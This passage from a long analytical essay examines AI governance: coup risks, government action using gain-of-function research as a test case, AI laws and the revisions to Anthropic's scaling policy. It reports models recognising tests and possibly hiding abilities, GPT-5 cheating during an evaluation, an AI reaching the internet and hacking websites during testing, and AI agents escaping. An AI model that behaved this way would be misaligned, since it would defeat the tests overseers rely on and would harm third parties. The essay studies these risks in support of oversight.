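Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained why such rules might matter in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They worried about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with built-in secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful abilities. A pivotal act depends on the last of these, since it works only if nobody else can stop it. The danger remains when a government takes over, because a head of state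 could also use AI to escape the usual checks. That weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that the American constitution and armed forces would keep a national project in order. The report recommends rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems.

Rivals still have to believe the promises. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and announced it publicly, but the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and built the largest such programme in history. An outsider can read a company's rules for its models but can't easily tell whether the company trained its most powerful internal system to follow them. Delaney considered a version for states, in which the United States would instruct its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. He suspected that the United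 States would not want to accept such strict limits.

Other statements from the same industry suggest the opposite. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points to a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which describes "robust military superiority" as a source of leverage for the United States and its allies. A Chinese official who read both texts might reasonably pay more attention to the essay.

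### From fear to catastrophe

Even if a plan to act alone does frighten rivals, it may not make a catastrophe more likely. Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that only a healthy lead would give democracies a margin for error, some of which they could use for safety. But frightened rivals can shrink that margin. In an invented example, the leader needs 12 months to build a superintelligence and its rival needs 24, so the lead is a year. If fear makes the rival work 50% faster, it finishes in 16 months and the lead falls to four. A six-month pause for safety, which would have left the leader ahead before, would now put it behind. It is unknown whether fear has that much effect, and a rival that is already working as fast as it can would not speed up at all.

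More competitors may also make a dictatorship less likely but a careless race more likely. In 2016 Brockman told a journalist that if many AI agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. OpenAI's founding may have had both effects, and the emails can't show which was larger. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, told the court that the winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity, but nobody has measured its effect.

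The Cold War record is also mixed. Belfield thinks the missile race may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during that crisis at between one in three and even. But the main early books on arms control also came out of this period of fear, and some of the people who worked on them helped bring about the first nuclear arms agreement between the superpowers in 1972.

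Sabotage could also reduce the risk from AI by slowing its development. Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China feels threatened and delays American AI by at least six months. This includes a 25% chance that the United States backs down, after which the two countries may negotiate a joint slowdown, and a 17% chance that it doesn't, in which case the risk of a major war is much higher. Delaney thought people could reasonably disagree about whether the risk was worth taking, depending partly on how hard they expect alignment to be without a long pause.

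## Will governments act in time?

Nearly every alternative to a pivotal act needs governments to do something difficult before a deadline that nobody knows. In 2022, sceptics proposed gain-of-function research as a test of whether they would. In this research, biologists make viruses more infectious or more deadly, hoping to learn how a pandemic might start. COVID-19 had just killed millions of people, and some suspected that it had come from a laboratory. If governments still hadn't banned the research, the sceptics argued, there was little reason to expect them to stop dangerous AI.

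### The argument from gain-of-function research

Wentworth put this question to Critch, whose alternative to a pivotal act relied on demonstrations to outsiders. Wentworth pointed out that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating gain-of-function research and frightening demonstrations of it, but still had not banned it. He thought such a ban should be much easier than one on dangerous AI, because people know what a plague looks like, while the central problems in AI are hard to notice, and because gain-of-function research has no giant economic incentive behind it.

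Critch wanted humanity to develop tools for disabling runaway AI. Yudkowsky challenged him to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be "vastly simpler". Until then, he regarded the proposal as a fairy tale about a brighter world.

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, thought the test had already been run. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to practice for AI by helping to make governments sane about biological risks, and in his view they tried valiantly and achieved approximately nothing. He stressed that the opposition was weak, since public money pays for many of the laboratories and he thought only about half a dozen researchers really wanted the work to continue.

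Several readers doubted that anyone had tried very hard to influence governments. One asked which campaigns Soares had in mind, and another, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, had found it easy to have an influence. A third said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major reform and expect many failures along the way. If so, a year or two of effort was too short a test.

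Others objected to drawing such a broad conclusion from one case. Governments had dealt with the Y2K computer bug, helped secure the weapons of the former Soviet Union and set up a system for tracking asteroids. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever had.

Kulveit questioned the comparison between COVID-19 and AI. A pandemic is terrible for people, but he thought COVID-19 had mostly made governments stronger. An AI that could convincingly overthrow a government would threaten the state directly. He therefore expected governments to react to AI, though he could not tell whether their reaction would help.

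Critch conceded that, as a detached observer, he might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but he didn't think it productive to give up on mainstream institutions. Wentworth said it was coherent to believe that regulation will probably fail and still prefer it because acting alone would be worse, though he didn't adopt that position himself. Another commenter argued similarly that if alignment looks impossible even with thirty years and huge sums of money, then a very difficult policy looks easy by comparison.

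In a later review of the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his prediction because governments had moved "marginally closer" to stopping work on AI capabilities over the previous year. He still did not expect a ban.

### What became of the test case

The United States had paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research before, but lifted the pause after three years. By 2025 a new oversight policy was ready. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace the policy.

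The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for an immediate end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It directed agencies to suspend such funding within the United States at least until the new policy was ready. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued its first instructions two days after the order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a second notice, issued on 18 June, on terminating or suspending projects.

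Officials had until 2 September 2025, 120 days, to write the replacement. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a disease spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. An independent board must review any experiment that might fall into this category before an agency funds it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

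In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. But it prohibits only paying for the research, and according to a footnote, stopping all of it would take a further statute. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and other countries are merely encouraged to stop. Stem-cell research shows the limits of such a policy. When the federal government restricted its funding on moral grounds, California paid for the work instead.

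Trump's order had also given officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop a strategy for research that receives no federal funding and to propose any legislation the strategy needed. In July 2026, the new policy still left a working group to explore such measures.

Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter oversight, thought the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that forty projects suspended in 2025 were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

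Part of the difficulty comes from the definition. Earlier policies used lists of pathogens, while the new one covers any biological agent and relies on experts to judge whether a dangerous outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood". A list misses dangers that nobody foresaw, but a researcher can check it. The new policy also exempts most purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents.

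One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The suspensions continue until the guidance and the review board are in place.

The claim that governments would not act even after a pandemic now looks too strong. But Soares had asked for a worldwide ban or something equally impressive, and by that standard his pessimism has held up. The order also gives Critch little support. It came more than five years after the pandemic began, and it blamed the Biden administration for allowing reckless research. Party politics played at least some part in it, so it is weak evidence that governments respond to careful demonstrations by neutral experts.

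The case also differs from AI in who funds the research. The US government could stop much of this research by ending its funding, but private companies pay for the most advanced AI. The closest comparison is therefore with privately funded virus research, which the new policy does not prohibit.

### What the AI laws require

Lawmakers have gone further with AI in one respect, by passing laws that bind private developers. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. All three use the amount of computation to decide which models need the most attention, because officials can measure it more easily than a model's ability. GovAI notes that all three laws also build on safety policies that companies had written for themselves. This is close to what Critch wanted, which was for the industry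 to help governments regulate it.

| Law | Training computation that triggers the strictest duties | Main effect | Largest fine | Can it stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations | Testing and risk reduction | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but the European Commission can order a model off the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Disclosure | $1 million per violation | No |
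| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 operations, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Disclosure | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |

The European law is the most demanding. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. Under Article 55, its developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

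These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate a model itself, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. However, Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that trained a dangerous system but released nothing in Europe could largely avoid these controls.

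California relies mostly on disclosure by developers. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Act protects employees who report serious dangers and requires regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally. The summaries matter because a system can be dangerous before its release.

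New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law follows California's more closely. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027.

The 20,000-chip training run in the earlier example took about 6 × 10^25 operations, so its developer would have to meet the strictest European duties but neither state's. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cited, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations after about two years, and so avoid the states' strictest duties.

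The fines differ even more. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million under the European law. California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties. A fine that size may discourage a company from hiding an incident, especially if bad publicity would hurt it more than the fine, but it would hardly outweigh the gains from winning a race.

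Even these modest state laws have opponents in Washington. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the president would need Congress or the courts to block one.

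Supporters of a single national standard have a reasonable argument, since fifty sets of rules could burden developers without making anyone safer. A federal law could also be stricter than California's. But if Congress overrode the states without imposing similar duties, American developers would have fewer obligations than before.

### Declarations and talks

National laws cannot control what other countries do, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have moved cautiously. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). MIRI had proposed secure communication as an early step toward a treaty, so even people who want a complete halt can count this as progress.

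Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

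Keeping a human involved in military decisions would reduce the danger of a machine starting or escalating a war, but it would not prevent either country from training a more capable system.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, which are among the most important developers. Shared alerts could still be useful, but the signatories can decide for themselves when a test is appropriate.

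Two weeks later, in a speech on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A secretary-general can put pressure on governments but can't compel them, and the United States and China can both veto Security Council decisions.

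### Whether any government can limit what companies build

None of these measures limits how capable an AI system may be or requires developers to get permission before starting a training run of any size. The strongest power they include is the Commission's power over access to the European market.

American controls on exports of advanced chips, introduced in October 2022, come closer because they restrict the hardware that Chinese developers can buy. In the debate about gain-of-function research, one commenter thought these controls had already shown that governments would treat AI differently, since he knew of nothing as disruptive and costly in the regulation of viruses. But the United States adopted the controls to hold back China, and they did not limit what American companies could build. The controls support Kulveit's prediction that governments would take AI seriously. They also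 show why he was unsure whether that would help, since a government that sees AI as a source of power may want more of it.

Unlike the AI laws, the new rules for virus research require a biologist who wants federal money for a potentially dangerous experiment to wait for a review board's recommendation, which should normally come within 90 days. The board can also check up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the rules. A comparable system for AI would require developers to submit their plans before training and let officials inspect some of the training runs that developers had called harmless.

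People disagreed in 2022 about whether a government could run such a system. One commenter imagined an office that had to approve every program and asked where it would find staff who could recognise an AGI from its code. He thought a limit based on computation would be easier to enforce. Another expected the job to be simpler than regulating the whole financial sector, because perhaps fewer than twenty Western companies could afford an AGI project costing over $1 billion. He admitted that regulation would probably not help much if as many people could build AGI as can run a hedge fund. Regulation therefore gets harder as the technology gets cheaper, which is a reason to set up the office early.

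Speed is at least as much of a problem as expertise. The new policy on virus research came 441 days after Trump's order, and the earlier deadline for agencies' guidance fell 120 days after that. That makes 561 days, about eighteen months, for rules on research the government was already funding. Karnofsky gave his fictional company a lead of six months to two years, so a government that started writing its rules when that lead began might not finish before it ended.

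Governments can act much faster when they already have the power they need, as NIH did when it issued instructions two days after the order. To act this quickly on AI, they would need authority to halt training, inspectors who know where the chips are, and some agreement with rival states. None of the three AI laws provides the authority to halt training.

On the record so far, Yudkowsky was too dismissive of the chance that governments would act, and Critch's hope that industry and governments could write rules together has partly come true. These rules mostly give governments information about what companies are doing, which is useful preparation for stronger action. But Karnofsky, who helped design the approach, did not expect regulation to become strong enough soon. GovAI quotes him as writing that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Its researchers replied that Anthropic, by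 its own reasoning, ought to campaign harder for such regulation.

### What would count as success or failure

The clearest success would be for a government to order a leading developer not to train a more dangerous system, and for the developer to obey. Its foreign rivals would have to be under the same restriction, and inspectors would have to be able to verify that they had stopped. It would be a smaller success if the European Commission withdrew a leading model from the market because of a catastrophic risk. This would show that a government was willing to give up something valuable, but the developer could carry on elsewhere.

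Guterres's timetable allows an earlier test. If by November 2027 the United States and China have accepted a framework with inspections and a limit on what anyone may build, the sceptics will have been badly wrong. Another declaration without limits would change little.

A catastrophe that governments could have prevented would be a decisive failure, but people might recognise failure before one happened. Suppose a developer reported, as the law required, that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could escape human control. If officials confirmed the report but lacked the power to stop the next training run, or did not use it, more evidence would be unlikely to help. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 was a milder warning. The Trump administration continued to reject a pause, though officials could still argue that the damage was too small to justify one.

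Congress has also not taken up Yudkowsky's dare to pass the law needed to stop dangerous gain-of-function research in private laboratories, where far less money is at stake than in AI. If it can't pass that law, we can hardly expect it to pass one against building certain AI systems.

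## Do capability thresholds stop dangerous development?

Where no government can halt training, developers have to apply capability thresholds to themselves. That works only if tests reveal a danger in time to act, and if a developer keeps to its thresholds when rivals ignore theirs. Anthropic has the longest record on both points because it published the first such policy, in September 2023. GovAI counted eleven other companies that had since followed.

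### Neither safe nor proven dangerous

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tied safeguards to levels of ability. One set, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, describes the main measures. Programs called classifiers block dangerous requests and answers for all but vetted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find "jailbreaks" (ways to get past the safeguards) and protects the model's weights against theft.

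Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping a novice build a weapon was low. It had not established that the model could provide such help. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He gave no figures from the trial and described its results as forthcoming.

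Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the situation in which a developer can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high.

Even a careful experiment can leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, 10 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with an AI's help, and 5 out of 100 complete it without help. The success rate has doubled, but the usual 95% margin of error on the five-point difference is about seven points either way. The AI might therefore have made no difference, or it might have more than tripled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference, the researchers would need over 400 people in each group, and the developer would probably have a stronger model by the time they finished.

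Larger effects don't necessarily settle the matter either. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from a virology trial. The control group's average score was 0.27, while the group with the most capable version of the AI averaged 0.68. But participants who used Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Officials could cite the scores as grounds for worry or the remaining failures as grounds for scepticism.

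METR's 2023 proposal assumed that a company would at some point be able to tell the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single point early enough that the company would not yet be imposing serious risk, but late enough that an appeal for global action would succeed. He expects a long period in which it is unclear whether the work is safe, and he thinks people would mostly see a company that paused during it as raising a false alarm.

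The width of the zone depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. If the law had required developers to show that their models were safe, Anthropic's inability to do so in May 2025 would have justified intervention without proof of danger. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had overestimated policymakers' interest in such a rule. The tests gave a useful warning, and Anthropic acted on it when the remedy was a manageable set of safeguards. But the same evidence would have been too weak to persuade a government to stop the industry.

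### Thresholds that moved

Barnes's team had begun with autonomous replication, and Anthropic's first policy treated that ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer automatically have to apply them. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

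The same revision removed a numerical safety margin. The first policy had set a sixfold buffer so that tests would give warning early enough to prepare before a model became dangerous. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict buffers with confidence using its methods. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic had also finished one round of testing three days late, but this matters much less than the missing buffer.

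Another change took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. Until then, the only insiders the security standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. After the change, it did not cover any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a jailbreak available to many users was the more likely danger. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and that protecting against skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

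Each of these changes had a plausible reason, but outsiders can't rely much on a threshold that the developer may redefine as its models approach it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment of its own models, the blogger Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would rather they honoured thresholds even when doing so seemed pointless, since people under pressure to release a model are good at finding reasons why a result should not count.

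### Measuring how fast AI speeds up AI research

The hardest threshold to apply is the one for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI does much of the work of improving AI, other dangerous abilities may arrive faster than developers can prepare for them.

In early 2026 the relevant threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model did too well on most of the available tests for them to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its staff.

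Two weeks after that decision, a new version of the policy replaced the threshold with one based on the speed of AI progress, and Anthropic has since revised the wording twice. Under the July 2026 definition, a company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the previous rate and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

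Over the following months, Anthropic and METR came to somewhat different conclusions:

- **14 August 2026.** Anthropic published a Risk Report covering the period up to 15 July, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.
- **5 November.** METR, which had seen the unredacted report, thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July.
- **9 November.** Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.
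- **10 November.** In a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared these documents and reported that METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised METR's wider findings that progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards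 thinking it had not crossed it by July.

METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treated the threshold as an early warning, so a company can cross it before there is serious danger.

The warning can still come late. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took at least 118 days to announce this. With AI improving at double speed, that is about eight months of progress at the old rate. The company had already warned investors in its October filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. Zinner pointed out that by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, researchers have already done the work that produced it. The policy reduces this delay by letting Anthropic count expected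 progress.

But outsiders find it harder to check a forecast than a test result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement for much of the reasoning. Barnes had wanted tests to give parties who distrust each other something to agree on, and tests are much less useful for this when the evidence is secret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

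### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

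A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do badly on it deliberately. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it had another AI review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that this was unlikely, although the review caught the model cheating many times. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. Its conclusion therefore depended on OpenAI's cooperation and on GPT-5's written reasoning reflecting what the model was doing. METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

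Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz thought this considerably weakened Anthropic's argument, because a dangerously misaligned model has more reason than any other to behave well when it recognises a test.

Some invented figures show how much it could matter if models recognise tests. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a test catches 90% of such models and never fails a safe one. A pass lowers the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the test four times out of five and then behaves perfectly. The test catches only 18% of misaligned models, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 0.8%, though the developer sees the same result.

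Testers can also lose track of what happens in their own tests. Mowshowitz pointed to an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities and, with enough effort, assess some kinds of misuse. But evaluations can't establish an upper bound, since a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right method. Nor can they reliably predict what future models will do, or assess the risk from AI systems acting on their own. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluations were valuable but should not be the main way of making AI safe.

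To apply a capability threshold, a developer needs an upper bound on what its model can do, because it has to know that the model is still below the threshold. Establishing this bound is less of a problem for misuse than for misalignment. A malicious user has to get the model to cooperate, and testers can try just as hard to do so. But a misaligned AI could hide an ability during a test and use it later.

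### The end of Anthropic's implied promise to pause

Even a clear result has no effect unless the developer acts on it. Until 2026, Anthropic seemed to have promised to do so. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Readers naturally concluded that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

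Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause, according to a GovAI footnote. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

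On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite that Karnofsky had led. The main changes were as follows.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever adequate safeguards were missing | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards against novices making weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Due at higher levels of ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
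| Planned safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels ahead | Set out for the next level only |
| Public reports | Mostly about individual models | A Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones every three to six months |

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals. If the company goes ahead with a model partly because rivals would create similar risks anyway, it must explain this in a Risk Report. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

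Anthropic retained two promises to delay development, both of which depend on its competitors. If it is about to develop a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic can't yet match their precautions. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, the situation that supporters of pivotal acts feared. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause at any time.

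### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company stopped to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic didn't think this situation had arisen yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

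Karnofsky put less emphasis on cooperation. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the two-developer game, they would race regardless of what the other developer did.

Karnofsky also thought Anthropic could not meet the old requirements in time. The next level of safeguards would have meant protecting model weights against state-backed attacks. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He cited a study by the research organisation RAND that concluded the highest level of security was not yet possible.

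Karnofsky's most important argument was that the thresholds discouraged honest assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

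Anthropic relieved this pressure by making the finding less burdensome, though an outside examiner with the power to decide could also have relieved much of it.

Events since then support both Karnofsky and his critics. Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold. By Karnofsky's account, a very similar threshold would previously have required a pause or slowdown. The declaration is what one would expect if the old penalty had discouraged honesty. But Anthropic continued development. Under the new policy, the declaration commits it to more security research, closer monitoring of its internal work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and further reports, which are useful precautions but don't stop development. The law may also have encouraged candour as much as the new policy did, because the declaration appeared in a document for investors,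 whom a company may not legally mislead.

### How others judged the change

GovAI researchers said they first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic dropping the commitment. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause could have sent a credible signal that the danger was serious. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

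They became more positive about Anthropic's revised policy as they studied it. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an open admission to a promise it wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much its models added to the risk. They also valued the Risk Reports, because a model can be dangerous inside a company before its public release. They regretted that Anthropic still set its own goals and judged its own progress, and suggested it could have promised minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals.

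The terms of outside review support their concern. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. This reflects well on the company, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish is not fully independent. The reviewers expected different terms in future because Anthropic had announced that it would give independent evaluators more access.

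Others were much harsher. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, accused the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors. The signatories include Soares, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* followed on 18 November 2026.

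The statement is right that the pledges are weaker, but "quietly" does not fairly describe the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and Karnofsky defended at length. The word fits the November declaration better, since Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Whether a pause was ever the plan

Karnofsky denied that Anthropic had abandoned the original purpose of scaling policies, saying that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. METR's 2023 text partly supports him, since its escape clause allowed for careless rivals. But a developer that used the clause had to admit that its own work was unsafe and that AI posed an immediate danger of catastrophe. This was a demanding condition, and a company that met it would have raised the alarm even if it didn't stop. Karnofsky now says he would tone down the language about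 immediate danger. He still thinks it is a mistake to get responsible companies to slow down alone.

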